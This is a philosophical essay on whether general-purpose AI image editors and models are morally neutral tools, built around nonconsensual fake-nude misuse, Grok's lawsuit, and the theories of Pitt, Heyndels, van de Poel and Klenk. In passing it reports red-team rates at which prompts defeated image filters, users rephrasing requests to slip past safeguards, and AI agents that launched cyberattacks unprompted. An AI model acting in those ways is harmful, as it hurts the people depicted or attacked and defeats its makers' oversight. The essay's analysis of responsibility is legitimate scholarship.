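# Is a General-Purpose AI Model a Neutral Tool? Design, Misuse and Moral Responsibility

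## What it means to call an AI model a neutral tool

The neutrality view of technology holds that a tool is neither good nor bad, and that only the person who uses it is responsible for the results. People usually explain the view with a simple object, and *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) collects several versions. The linguist Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry wrote that satellite navigation began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps to deliver pizzas. The slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people" expresses the same view, and the philosopher Joseph Pitt adapted it for the title of his 2014 defence, one of the few detailed defences by philosophers. More often people take the view for granted. Developers can also appeal to it to escape responsibility for what their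 inventions lead to. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) adds that the view favours a general policy of free and open innovation, with the consequences left to users.

People now talk about AI models in the same way. Elavsky (2025), in *Stop saying that AI is just a tool*, complained of hearing the phrase constantly. *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*, a January 2026 Ars Technica article about child sexual abuse material (CSAM), quotes a user of the social network X who defended Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Other users had made sexualised pictures of real people with Grok, and this user wrote that blaming it was "like blaming a pen for writing something bad". The British member of parliament Jess Asato is now suing the company, since renamed SpaceXSI, in the High Court in London over such pictures of her,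 and its defence includes a more careful version of that argument. According to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), the company denies breaching data protection law partly because it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". Asato accuses it of posing as "a neutral bystander".

An image editor that runs on an AI model is a simpler case. A user uploads a photograph, types what should change and gets the altered picture back. Most people use it for edits like removing strangers from a beach or brightening a grey sky. One man uploads a photograph of a woman he works with and asks the editor to make her appear naked. On the neutrality view, he has done wrong, but neither the editor nor the company behind it bears any responsibility.

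### Who decides how the editor behaves

The model inside the editor is general-purpose, meaning that people can use it for many tasks its makers did not individually plan for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, counts both image generators and language systems such as chatbots as general-purpose AI. Developers train such a model instead of writing it rule by rule. An algorithm runs through an enormous number of examples and adjusts the strengths of the connections in a network, called weights, until the outputs improve. A product like ChatGPT is a system, which combines one or more models with an interface, filters and other software. People make decisions at each of these layers and, unlike a maker of hammers, can revise many of them after the product is on sale.

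Developers first shape an image model by choosing the pictures it learns from, and they can leave some out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for a real image editor, describes filters that reduce personal information and explicit material in the training data. Developers then refine the model by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the others. OpenAI's earlier *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 suggests how much training can matter. OpenAI tested two modes of the product with the same prompts, written to provoke forbidden pictures. Before any filter was applied, the instant mode produced a forbidden picture in 22.0% of attempts (685 of 3,112) and the "thinking" mode in 6.7% (464 of 6,944, over repeated runs). OpenAI attributes the gap to training that taught the thinking model to turn a bad request into a harmless picture. That mode also reasons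 and can search the web before it draws, so training may not explain the whole difference. Still, the prompts were identical, so the gap came from how the modes were built, and a pen has no comparable influence on what its user produces.

System instructions are text that the company adds to every user's request. In *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, Salvaggio (2026) recalls that in 2025 Grok briefly answered questions on nearly any subject with warnings about "white genocide", and that the company blamed an employee for tampering with these instructions. Some companies also use software to rewrite the request before it reaches the image model, usually without the user's knowledge. One added line might tell the image editor not to change a real person's clothing. Such instructions are easy to write, but Salvaggio concedes that users can easily get around them.

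Filters are programs, separate from the model, that inspect requests and pictures. OpenAI's editor uses them to check the typed request, the uploaded photograph, and the finished picture before the user sees it. A system refuses a request when it declines to carry it out, which is different from making the request slower or more expensive. OpenAI tested two models for Images 2.5. When prompts sought sexual images from one of them, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, it returned a harmless picture 10.4% of the time, the filters blocked 89.1%, and a forbidden picture reached the user in 0.52% of cases. On political prompts, 90.4% produced harmless pictures and the filters blocked 9.2%. OpenAI made all these prompts deliberately hard, so the figures do not show how often ordinary users get forbidden pictures.

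The interface determines where the edit button sits and what happens to a finished picture. Grok, as Salvaggio points out, posted its pictures straight to X by default, whereas Photoshop does not publish a user's work. Price is another layer. When xAI limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers, Fortune (2026) noted that people with credit card details on file are, at least in theory, easier to identify. A subscription therefore charges the man with the photograph and attaches his name to the request.

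The last decision is how to release the model. A company that offers it as an app controls every layer. If the company instead offers an application programming interface (API), through which other firms' software sends requests to the model, control is split between the developer, which trained the model, and the deployer, which builds a product on it with its own instructions and buttons. The developer can also publish the weights for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, leave out the filters and train it further, and the developer cannot take it back. If an image editor's protection against sexual images lay mostly in its filters, the downloaded model would lack most of that protection. "Designer" here means whoever decides how a model behaves and how people get access to it, whether developer or deployer.

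### Misuse, accident and malfunction

A person misuses a system when they use it to wrong or harm others. The man who uses the editor to undress his colleague in a picture misuses it even if he never shows anyone the result, because he can wrong her without her finding out. The *International AI Safety Report* has a similar category called malicious use. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary, this covers cases where someone intentionally causes harm with AI, while a malfunction is when the system fails or operates outside its intended limits. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* lists intimate images made without consent under malicious use, along with fraud and blackmail.

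In an accident, someone causes harm without that purpose. Suppose a shopkeeper asks the editor to sharpen a blurred face from a security camera. The model fills the gaps with invented detail, the shopkeeper shares the result in good faith, and the neighbours accuse an innocent man. The shopkeeper may have been careless, but carelessness is a different fault from the colleague's.

A system can also act wrongly when nobody asked it to. Someone might ask the editor to remove a lamp post and get back a picture in which the woman beside it is undressed. More serious cases have already happened with AI agents, systems that take actions as well as producing words or pictures. AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) concerns cyberattacks that two OpenAI models carried out on their own. Quiggin (2026), in *We don’t need to panic about AI*, considers a case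 in which an innocent prompt, "find Australian medicine statistics", ends in the breach of a website. He argues that the system's creators should be held responsible, since a piece of code cannot be. The IEET essay attributes the neutrality view's appeal to the fact that there has nearly always been a human user to praise or blame. The view has little to offer in these cases, because the user did nothing wrong.

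Users can misuse a system that also goes beyond what they typed. This happened with Grok if, as Asato alleges, the company behind it "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details".

### Three claims under one word

Someone who calls the image editor neutral could be making a claim about values, about behaviour or about blame.

Philosophers call the claim about values the neutrality thesis. It holds that technological artefacts cannot themselves embody moral values, so only their uses are good or bad. Pitt defends it by arguing that nobody can detect such values by examining an object. Heyndels stresses the word "cannot". The thesis covers every possible artefact, so one good counterexample would refute it. But that would not show that other artefacts embody values, and a critic could reject the thesis because of gas chambers and still regard an image editor as neutral.

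The claim about behaviour, or the no-influence claim, is that the editor does not change what people do. On this account, a man who uses the editor to humiliate a colleague would have found another way to do it without the editor. This is a causal claim, so evidence can count for or against it. Much of the argument over it concerns what philosophers and designers call affordances, roughly what an artefact lets people do and how easily.

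The claim about blame, or the user-only claim, is that makers are not responsible for what users do with their products. It is usually the claim with money at stake. The defence of Grok quoted by Ars Technica rests this claim on a comparison with a pen, which nobody should blame because it "doesn't decide what gets written". That is true of a pen, but the comparison leaves out the people who set up Grok's instructions and filters.

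Any of these claims can be true while another is false. Even if the neutrality thesis is true and values exist only in people, putting an edit button under every photograph on a social network could raise the number of fake nudes, just as ice on a road slows traffic without having any values. The company could also be to blame, for instance if it supplied the editor to a customer who had said he wanted it for making fake nudes. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li has said that tools have no independent values and that their values are human ones. That sounds like the neutrality thesis, but Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *'Tools don't have independent values — their values are human values'*, takes it to mean that an AI tool reflects the values of those who build and deploy it.

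Suppose the neutrality thesis is false. Heyndels holds that an artefact's values depend on what most people use it for as well as on what its maker intended. By that standard, an editor built to restore damaged family photographs could come to embody a bad value if most of its users began using it to digitally undress strangers. If nobody could have foreseen this, the maker is not yet to blame. By contrast, an app built for undressing people that nobody ever downloaded changes no one's behaviour, so the no-influence claim is true of it. But its maker's purpose was vile, and a critic who judges an artefact's values by its maker's intentions will call the app bad too.

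Someone can also accept the claim about behaviour without the claim about blame, or the reverse. Even if the man had two other editors open and would have made the picture anyway, a company that knew his purpose and served him still took part in what he did. Conversely, a defender of the user-only claim can admit that easy editing multiplies the abuse and still hold that each user alone is responsible for what they freely decide to do. Whether this last position is right is a hard question, and figures about rates of abuse will not settle it alone.

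### What it takes to be responsible

In the most familiar sense, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they deserve praise or blame for it. This differs from legal liability, since the law sometimes makes people pay for harm that was nobody's fault and imposes no liability for much bad conduct. Philosophers disagree about the details of moral responsibility, but the usual conditions are that a person helped cause the outcome, knew or should have known what they were doing, and had control over it. The last two conditions go back to Aristotle, who excused people for what they did under force or through ignorance, unless the ignorance was their own fault.

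The condition of causal contribution is easy to satisfy. The man who typed the request contributed to the fake picture. So did the company, since this picture would not exist without its editor, and so did the manufacturer of the camera that took the original. Nobody blames the camera's manufacturer, which suggests that the other two conditions mostly determine who is to blame.

A company can meet the knowledge condition by knowing that some users will do this sort of thing, even if it doesn't know about this man or this photograph. Ignorance is not always an excuse, either. Heyndels argues that people who create new technologies for a great many users have a heavy responsibility to assess the possible harm, so a designer who never did so may be culpably ignorant. The question of ignorance now matters less for image editors, because OpenAI itself writes that the greater realism of Images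 2.5 could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes, including sexual images of real people. OpenAI therefore cannot plead ignorance of the general danger, even if it did not foresee the details.

Control depends on what someone could have done differently and how easily, which varies by layer. A company that runs its own app can change a filter the same day. A deployer that rents the model through an API can change its own product but cannot retrain the model. A developer that has published the weights has given up most of its control over later copies, so any blame has to attach mainly to the training and the decision to publish. All three conditions also come in degrees, which is one reason to distrust arguments that hold one party wholly responsible and clear everyone else.

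Responsibility can mean blame for past harm or a duty to prevent future harm, and someone can have that duty without having done anything blameworthy. If the editor's makers took every reasonable care and users still found a phrase that slipped past the filters, the makers may deserve no blame for the first pictures. Once complaints arrive, however, the makers know about the phrase and are the ones able to block it, so they are to blame for later pictures if they do nothing. Asato's lawsuit involves both kinds of responsibility. Her claims for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law concern pictures that users have already made. She also seeks a court order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from producing more of them. Claims Journal reports that SpaceXSI denies she is entitled to the order.

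## The neutrality thesis and the arguments against it

The strong version of the neutrality thesis, as Heyndels calls it, is the claim that artefacts cannot embody moral values. This is the version most philosophers argue about. He defines an artefact as something people deliberately make to do a particular job, such as a hammer, a bridge or a sea dike. Because the claim is about what is possible, a critic can refute it by describing an imaginary artefact that would embody a moral value if somebody built it.

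The weak version of the neutrality thesis allows that artefacts embody values but adds that these values always conflict and cancel out, leaving every artefact neutral overall. Heyndels is unsure whether values can be added up in this way and, if they can, whether the total would always be zero. The weak version may appeal to people who think an AI model's good and bad uses balance out, but it needs different arguments from the strong version.

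### Pitt's argument

Pitt's *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014) gives the fullest defence of the strong version of the neutrality thesis. It appears in Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, which also includes one of the main arguments against the thesis, by Ibo van de Poel and Kroes.

Pitt starts by defining a value as a person's or group's endorsement of some state of affairs, where the endorsement moves them to act. Someone who values honesty tries to be honest, even if he sometimes fails. By this definition, a person who says he wants to end poverty but does nothing about it doesn't value ending it.

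Pitt then asks where a value could be in an artefact. His main example is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that the planner Robert Moses made them low to keep out buses, and with them the black New Yorkers who depended on buses to reach the beaches. Even if Moses did, Pitt cannot see how to tell which number on a bridge's drawing, such as its height or the depth of its roadbed, is a value. At the site he finds only bricks, stones and pavement, and he asks of the values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?" Moses may well have had racist intentions, but Pitt does not think the bridges contain them.

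The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If an artefact embodies moral values, it must be possible to identify them empirically in the artefact.
2. It is not possible to identify moral values empirically in an artefact.
3. Therefore artefacts cannot embody moral values.

Pitt's fallback argument, which he says he defends more seriously, is that even if artefacts could embody values, each would embody so many that saying so would tell us nothing. He thinks every decision involves values, including a scientist's decision about which hypothesis to test. A new product involves decisions by managers who choose to bid for the contract, designers who argue over proposals, and people in production and marketing. Users bring values of their own. At Virginia Tech, Pitt's university, the football stadium may mean prestige to the president and a professional career to a player. An F-16 fighter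 flying over a home game delights the crowd, but it can also kill people. Pitt sees no principled way to single out one of these values as the artefact's own.

Pitt still holds designers and makers responsible, along with the owner, for whether a machine works properly. If a car hits a child because its brakes were faulty, he blames the people who installed or inspected them. He thinks his opponents make excuses easy, because anyone who attributes values to machines can then blame the machine. So even if Pitt is entirely right about values, it does not follow that only users are responsible, and he does not appear to believe that they are.

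### Do values have to be identifiable?

Pitt's argument depends heavily on his definition of a value. He admits that it would be cheating simply to define values as something artefacts cannot have. Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, argue that his definition fails by his own standard. A bridge cannot endorse anything, so defining values as endorsements rules out a bridge having values before any bridge has been examined. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), makes a similar complaint and adds that people can value things without any motive to act, as he values the beauty of mathematics but has no wish to practise it.

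Heyndels argues that Pitt makes a simpler mistake, confusing values such as fairness, loyalty and autonomy with the act of endorsing them. Once the two are separated, critics of neutrality need to show that a sea dike itself can serve or violate a value such as safety, not that it has attitudes.

Miller rejects both of Pitt's premises. He objects to the requirement that values be identifiable because whether a value is present doesn't depend on whether anyone can find it. A blind woman might admire great archers and collect their memorabilia, yet be unable to recognise a great archer in front of her. He also thinks values in technology are often effective because people overlook them. A law that kept black New Yorkers off the beaches would probably have met opposition, but few people wonder about the height of a bridge.

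Heyndels thinks both points fail. Empirical evidence includes more than sight, and the blind woman might recognise a fine archer from how the archer talks about archery or how steadily she draws her bow. It is also enough if some people can identify the value. Someone who cannot program could never tell from the code whether X artificially boosts its owner's posts, but a programmer could. To refute the requirement, Miller would need an example of a value that nobody could identify, and he does not give one.

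Heyndels does not defend the requirement either, and Pitt never says who must be able to identify the values. But a critic gains little by rejecting it, because if the values in an image editor were undetectable in principle, they could not help anyone decide how to build one.

The premise that nobody can identify values in artefacts is more open to challenge. Miller argues that people regularly do so. The designers of a computer game that taught girls to program named autonomy and gender equity as guiding values in their design documents. A road danger sign embodies safety partly through its shape and the way it reflects headlights, since a sign that dazzled drivers would not protect them. Miller generalises that an artefact embodies a value if its function involves that value, it needs certain physical features to perform the function well, and there is no other reasonable justification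 for those features.

Heyndels replies that Pitt could accept these examples and keep his conclusion. Perhaps only a certain kind of sign can warn drivers, but the metal still contains no concern for their lives. If an artefact is only a physical object, it cannot contain a value.

Heyndels therefore denies that artefacts are merely physical objects. A complete physical description of a hammer would give its mass and shape but not its purpose, and without knowing its purpose nobody could say whether it was a good hammer. A car, unlike a boulder, can malfunction, because people made it to do something that it can fail to do. Artefacts have both a physical structure and a function that depends on what people intend, and engineers routinely describe their products in both ways.

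This is a strong reply, partly because Pitt relies on functions himself. He writes about brakes failing and about who is responsible for a machine's "proper function", but the function of a car's brakes has no colour or weight. If his test rules out values because nobody can weigh them, it rules out functions too.

### From functions to values

Heyndels still has to show that people can identify functions through ordinary research, and that doing so helps them identify values. He uses "function" broadly. Sometimes a function explains why a thing exists, as turning lights on and off explains why there are light switches. The explanation can come from users instead of the inventor. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but that use helps explain why dynamite still exists. A function can also go unnoticed. A totem pole may strengthen a tribe's sense of identity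 although no member of the tribe intended it to. An artefact may also contribute to a larger system without existing for that reason. Heyndels borrows an example from Miller, an HP camera that in 2009 tracked a white woman's face but not a black man's. We can see how such products add to existing inequality without supposing that HP wanted this.

Researchers already study all of these. Historians look for evidence of what a builder wanted, anthropologists ask what an object does for a community, and anyone with suitable data can test whether a camera fails one group more often than another. They can be wrong, but Heyndels points out that anyone who thinks functions can't be identified would have to dismiss a good deal of respectable science.

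Heyndels moves from functions to values by noting that people can morally approve or disapprove of an intention. He thinks we are justified in saying that an artefact embodies the corresponding value if the evidence shows that someone made it for an evil purpose and that people mostly used it for that purpose. He says the camera, whose harm was unintended, goes against the value of fairness because it contributes to inequality.

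A defender of neutrality should object that an archive might show that a planner wanted to keep black families off a beach and that his bridge did so, but could not show that this was wrong, which is a moral judgement. Pitt could accept the history, agree with the judgement, and still insist that the wrong was entirely the planner's. Heyndels can answer that the purpose is part of what makes the structure an artefact, so to condemn the purpose is already to condemn the artefact. That works against Pitt, who claimed there was nothing in an artefact for a value to attach to, but less well against someone who agrees that artefacts have purposes and prefers to reserve words like "evil" for people. Heyndels himself writes that the values in artefacts derive from human action or culpable ignorance, and that humans are the proper targets of blame, so much of his remaining disagreement with such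 a person is about words.

### Gas chambers, benches, dikes and bridges

The Nazi death camps are the hardest case for the neutrality thesis. Miller draws on a study by the philosopher Eric Katz, who compared the camps' furnaces with ordinary cremation furnaces. The camp furnaces had more chambers, to burn bodies faster. They had no ornament, and they did not keep each person's ashes separate, since no mourners would be collecting them. The gas chambers were built for efficient killing and for secrecy. The physical details and the actual use match the designers' purpose, and the details make little sense without it.

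Miller thinks the case also shows that the debate has practical consequences. He argues that if gas chambers were neutral, an engineer who received an order for one would have to weigh its possible good uses against its bad ones, whereas there is nothing to weigh if they embody evil. This seems overstated, since an engineer who believes in neutrality can refuse the order because he knows what the customer will do with it. Miller calls this a weaker reason, but the near certainty of mass murder is a strong enough reason for any engineer to refuse.

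Public benches are a more ordinary example. Some cities put spikes on them to stop homeless people from sleeping there, and others divide them into single seats with high bars. Miller's principle applies only if the feature has no other reasonable justification, and spikes clearly have none. A council might say that the bars help older people to stand up, and someone would have to check the minutes and the designer's instructions to find out whether that was the reason. It can therefore be harder to establish what values one bench embodies than another, even when both keep the same people from sleeping on them.

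The same reasoning applies to good values. Van de Poel and Kroes give the example of a sea dike, whose function is to protect the land behind it from flooding. Legal standards and engineering requirements for dikes refer directly to safety, so it is hard to separate what a dike does from the value it serves. Cutting bread, by contrast, may help someone stay healthy, but health is not part of a bread knife's function, which is to cut. The dike example also helps answer Pitt's complaint about too many values. The engineers may have cared about their careers and the contractors about money, but the dike has to meet a standard for safety, so singling out that value is not arbitrary.

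Winner's bridges are the most famous example but the least well supported. Winner relied on evidence from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, which Bernward Joerges disputed in 1999, and it is unclear whether the bridges made it impossible to reach the beaches by public transport. Critics of neutrality often use the example anyway. Van de Poel and Kroes accept Winner's story for the sake of argument, because a planner could have built low bridges for that reason and with that effect, and a possible case is enough to refute the strong version of the neutrality thesis. They count the racism as an intended side effect, since the function of such a bridge is only to carry one road over another.

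Pitt's argument does not depend on the historical dispute either, and he mentions it only in a footnote. He thinks that even if Moses had been thoroughly racist, there would be no racism in the concrete. Resolving the dispute would therefore not settle the disagreement between Pitt and his critics. But the dispute illustrates Heyndels's point about research, because Joerges was contesting evidence about what a bridge was for, which would make no sense if nobody could ever identify an intended function.

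Miller uses the bridges to answer Pitt's charge that talk of embodied values is trivial, arguing that structures last even when opinions change. If Winner was right, the bridges went on excluding people long after segregation had lost its respectability. Miller adds that making the New York subway accessible to disabled people would now mean digging much of it up, although planning for them at the start was feasible. Software varies more in how easily it can be changed, since system instructions are easy to replace and published weights are not.

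### Values that designers put in on purpose

Van de Poel and Kroes develop a general account from cases like the dike. It concerns things that are valuable for their own sake, not merely as a means to something else. Such value can still depend on a thing's relations to people. For instance, a mother's wedding ring may matter for its own sake, but only because it was hers.

On their account, an artefact embodies a value if its designed features can achieve or contribute to that value in appropriate circumstances, and if they can do so because the artefact was designed for that value. A pacemaker so badly made that it would probably kill its owner fails the first condition, so it does not embody the value of saving lives, however good its designers' intentions. Someone could commit murder with a bread knife, but the knife does not embody murder, since it was not designed for that purpose.

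Van de Poel and Kroes also distinguish the value an artefact embodies from the value people realise when they use it. A speed bump embodies traffic safety. If someone installed one on a racetrack, where drivers tried to take it as fast as they could, it would not make anyone safer, even though its designers made it for that purpose.

The philosopher Michael Klenk objects to making the values an artifact embodies depend so heavily on its designers' intentions, and Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, agrees with him. One problem is that intentions are hard to know. A designer might choose wood because it is cheap, local or pleasant to touch, and no one could tell which from the finished object. Documents can help when they survive, but copying raises a second problem. If another manufacturer reproduced a product exactly, but for a different purpose, the original and the copy would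 have the same parts and do the same things, yet on this account they could embody different values.

Klenk's other main objection is that users cannot change what designers intended. If value depended on those intentions, a well-meant product that everyone began to use for harm could lose its original value by becoming unable to serve it, but could not acquire a bad one. Klenk instead locates value in affordances, the actions that an artefact makes more likely.

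Heyndels can answer the objection about change because he counts what most users do with an artefact as well as what its maker wanted. Besides its originally intended function, an artefact can have what he calls an intended use function. When this use function changes, the value the artefact embodies can change too.

This deals with change but only partly with Klenk's other worries. It helps that use is easier to observe than intention, and Heyndels would add that finding out what a designer wanted is often difficult but not impossible. Identical copies can still differ in value, now because of their users as well as their makers. That is not much of a problem for some values, since a perfect replica of a mother's wedding ring is not her ring. But it is stranger for safety, since two identical dikes hold back the same amount of water, whatever their builders intended.

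The appeal to what "most" users do also runs into trouble when a tool is used very widely. If one in every thousand edits made with an image editor is abusive, almost all of its use is innocent, but a hundred million edits would still include a hundred thousand abusive ones. Heyndels can call this a harmful function that nobody designed, but he gives no rule for weighing it against the innocent use.

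### An AI model trained to refuse

Suppose the company behind the image editor trains its model to refuse requests to undress people. On van de Poel and Kroes's account, the model embodies a value, something like respect for the people in photographs, if the developers trained it in order to protect those people and the training enables it to do so. The model is a better example than a bridge in one way, because developers can write down what they are training for and measure whether they succeeded.

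It also exposes a weakness in the account. Van de Poel and Kroes suggest that people can discover what an artefact embodies by observing its proper use. But nobody who uses the editor properly asks it to undress a colleague, so proper use would never reveal the refusal. The "appropriate circumstances" for a refusal have to include misuse, just as those for a lock include attempted burglary. A refusal that gave way whenever the user rephrased the request would resemble the bad pacemaker, because the product would not do what its designers rightly intended.

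Real models fall in between. OpenAI's "thinking" mode, for example, turned most bad requests into harmless pictures, but not all. Van de Poel and Kroes give no threshold for success. It seems more sensible to treat embodying a value as a matter of degree than to look for the percentage at which a model starts to embody one.

The model is also only one part of the product. Van de Poel has since extended the account to whole AI systems, which he takes to include people and social rules as well as software. Such a system embodies a value if it serves that value because of parts that people designed to serve it, even if its other parts do not embody the value. For example, an image editor might have a model that will draw anything and filters that block sexual pictures of real people. The editor as a whole embodies some respect for those people because of its filters. If the company publishes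 the model's weights without the filters, it releases a part that does not embody that value.

A model can also lose its values after release. Van de Poel argues in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* that AI systems are harder to control than older technology, and more prone to unintended consequences, because they learn and evolve. Even when a model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, someone who has downloaded them can train the model to stop refusing requests. Van de Poel accepts that users as well as engineers can redesign an artefact and so change the values it embodies. On that view, the altered model is a new design, and the person who altered it is one of its designers. This answers part of Klenk's objection about change while still tying an artefact's values to its designers' intentions.

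Models also show moral leanings that may be unplanned. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave models from most of the major providers a survey based on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory of moral foundations, which sorts moral judgements by concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models relied on different foundations from one another and from a representative sample of people, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such tests, reports that models generally tend towards Western liberal values.

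These researchers' scores partly meet Pitt's demand to be shown the values. They also weaken his argument from too many values, since a model that learned from the writing of millions of people can still lean measurably in one direction. But it is unclear what the scores measure. The same review found that models can display different values when a prompt assigns them a different profile, so a score may describe a model only under one set of instructions. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) attributes the values in a model's outputs to patterns in its training data and warns against treating models as moral agents. Pitt would agree that a model endorses nothing, but Heyndels's definition does not require endorsement, because a model's answers can favour fairness or undermine it without the model endorsing either.

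The accounts disagree about what to call a bias that a model picked up from its data by accident. Heyndels would call it a harmful unintended function, like that of the HP camera, if it contributes to inequality. Van de Poel would not say that the model embodies a bad value, because nobody designed it for one. He holds that when a technology keeps producing bad effects, its designers are obliged to redesign it, and that until they do, it fails to embody the good value it should have. On either view, a developer that learns its model treats one group worse than another must make the same repair, though whether it is to blame for the harm so far also depends on what it knew and could control.

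## Affordances: what a design makes easy, hard or tempting

An affordance is what an artefact enables particular people to do in particular circumstances, and how easily they can do it. An image editor on a phone lets a man who has never learned to retouch photographs make a fake nude in seconds. He could already have made one with professional software, but only after weeks of practice. Klenk objects to tying an artefact's values to its designers' intentions, and ties them to its affordances instead. The idea is also useful to people who don't care whether artefacts have values. It is hard to test the no-influence claim, that the editor does not change what people do, without some account of how a design could change behaviour.

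### From Gibson to Norman

The psychologist James Gibson made up the noun "affordance", as he explains in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception. The affordances of an environment are what it offers an animal, "either for good or ill". A surface that is level, flat, wide and rigid affords standing, and if it is also knee-high it affords sitting. We have to measure affordances relative to the animal, because a surface that is knee-high for an adult is too high to be knee-high for a child, and a pond supports a water bug but not a person. Affordances are still facts about the world, since a cliff edge affords falling off even if nobody has noticed it.

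Gibson took the idea from the Gestalt psychologists but changed it. Kurt Lewin had written about an object's *Aufforderungscharakter*, which one translator rendered as "invitation character". Kurt Koffka argued that a postbox has this character only for someone who needs to post a letter. Gibson replied that a postbox affords posting letters to anyone who can write and lives where there is a postal service, whether or not they have a letter to post that day. He separated what people can do with a thing from what they feel drawn to do with it, and used "affordance" only for what they can do. Later writers have often mixed the two up again, and psychologists still argue about what affordances are, as *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026), a recent rereading of the chapter, notes.

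Don Norman brought the word "affordance" into design in 1988. In *Affordances and Design*, he admits that he should have written "perceived affordance", because designers care mostly about what users think they can do. Every computer screen affords touching, but only some screens respond. A user can click anywhere on a screen, so the designer needs to know whether the user realises that clicking an icon would do something useful, not whether the icon "affords clicking". An image editor might be able to undress people in photographs for months before most of its users find out. A button or a sample picture would then tell them about an ability they already had.

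### Six ways to afford

In *Theorizing Affordances*, the sociologists Davis and Chouinard (2016) argue that artefacts afford actions to different degrees, though people often talk as if an artefact either affords an action or doesn't. A staircase, for example, can be easy to climb, hard to climb or too steep to climb at all. They describe these degrees with six verbs, saying that artefacts request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse and allow actions. The verbs are metaphors, and Davis and Chouinard trace demands and refusals back to human designers.

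Requests and demands push the user towards an action. A speed bump is a request to slow down, because drivers can still take it fast if they accept the jolt. Facebook's gender category was a demand, because new users could not finish registering without choosing one. Encouraging, discouraging and refusing concern things the user already wants to do. For example, some cars refuse to lock while the key is in the ignition and the engine is running. An artefact allows an action when its design neither helps nor hinders that action much.

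The same design can have different effects on different people. Davis and Chouinard name three conditions that matter: whether a user knows about an action (perception), whether they have the physical and mental skill for it (dexterity), and whether custom and institutions support their doing it (legitimacy). For a long time, Gmail's option to unsend an email lay several clicks deep in its settings, so in practice it was unavailable to people who had never heard of it. Stairs block a wheelchair user. A car that will not start without its key stops most people from driving it away, but only slows down a thief who can rewire the ignition. The law also bars people from driving a car until they have a licence.

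An image editor's filters work in much the same way. They stop most people who ask for a fake nude, but only delay someone who knows a phrase that gets past them. A company that tests its filters only on ordinary users therefore learns little about what the most skilled users can do with its product. Legitimacy matters too, because having to make the request through an employer's account, where colleagues might see it, may deter a man who would make it alone on his phone, even though the model is the same.

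### Functions, features and tools for AI

An affordance differs from a function, because an artefact has many affordances that nobody intended, and natural objects have affordances without any function. Gibson's example is a stone, which can serve as a missile, a paperweight, a hammer or the bob of a pendulum.

Affordances also differ from features and outcomes. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (2024), which applies Davis's framework to AI, places affordances between an artefact's properties and what people do with it. The editor's upload button is a feature, and a finished fake is an outcome. The affordance is the possibility of using the button to make the fake, which is greater for some users than for others.

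*Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) offers a formal definition. It treats an affordance as a relation among actors, objects and environments, each described by its properties. In other words, an affordance is a set of triples:

(actor, object, environment)

A triple of actor, object and environment belongs to the set if that actor can perform the action with that object in that environment. For the action of making a convincing fake nude, one such triple would be an untrained man, an unfiltered editor and a phone with a colleague's photograph on it. If a pencil replaces the editor, the triple is no longer in the set. Under this definition, no object affords anything by itself. But the definition covers only whether an action is possible, so it leaves out the degrees that Davis and Chouinard care about.

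AI safety researchers use "affordances" in another sense, for the tools and access that people give an AI system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines them as the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world. A model may be able to write a persuasive email, for example, but it can't send one without access to an email account. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) scores the "action affordances" of a test scenario from 1 to 10, with a purely advisory conversation scoring 1. The grader rates what the scenario makes available to the model, whether or not the model uses it. Gibson likewise held that an affordance exists even if no one acts on it. But in this sense the actor is the AI system, whereas in arguments about misuse it is the person using the system.

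### Klenk's affordance account

In 2021 Klenk proposed that an artefact's values depend on the abilities it gives people. On his definition, an artefact *x* embodies a value *V* if and only if *x* affords an ability *A* to a set of subjects *S* in conditions *C*, and there is reason to respond to *A* positively or negatively. *V* is positive if the reason is to respond positively and negative if it is to respond negatively.

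The definition doesn't mention designers, so identical copies have the same value in the same conditions, and an artefact's value can change when the conditions do. Klenk supports the account with an argument in five steps:

1. Artefacts have affordances.
2. Affordances are response-dependent properties.
3. So artefacts have response-dependent properties.
4. Response-dependent properties are values.
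5. So artefacts embody values.

Klenk calls a property response-dependent if it depends partly on the artefact and partly on its context, including its users. He insists that such properties are objective. A tomato is red even in the dark, because it would look red to normal observers in normal light. Someone can be disposed to panic in confined spaces without ever having been in one. Klenk needs this point because, if an affordance existed only when somebody perceived or used it, a defender of neutrality could say that the value came entirely from the use.

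The first three steps are plausible, but the fourth is false as Klenk states it. By his definition, being too wide for a particular doorway is a response-dependent property of a sofa, but it is not a moral value. In his own explanation, he claims only that some response-dependent properties are valuable or disvaluable, in the way that a disposition to tell the truth is valuable. The fourth step should therefore say that we have moral reasons to welcome or oppose some of the affordances of artefacts. The conclusion then follows only if having such an affordance is enough to embody a value, which Klenk asserts in his definition and Pitt would deny.

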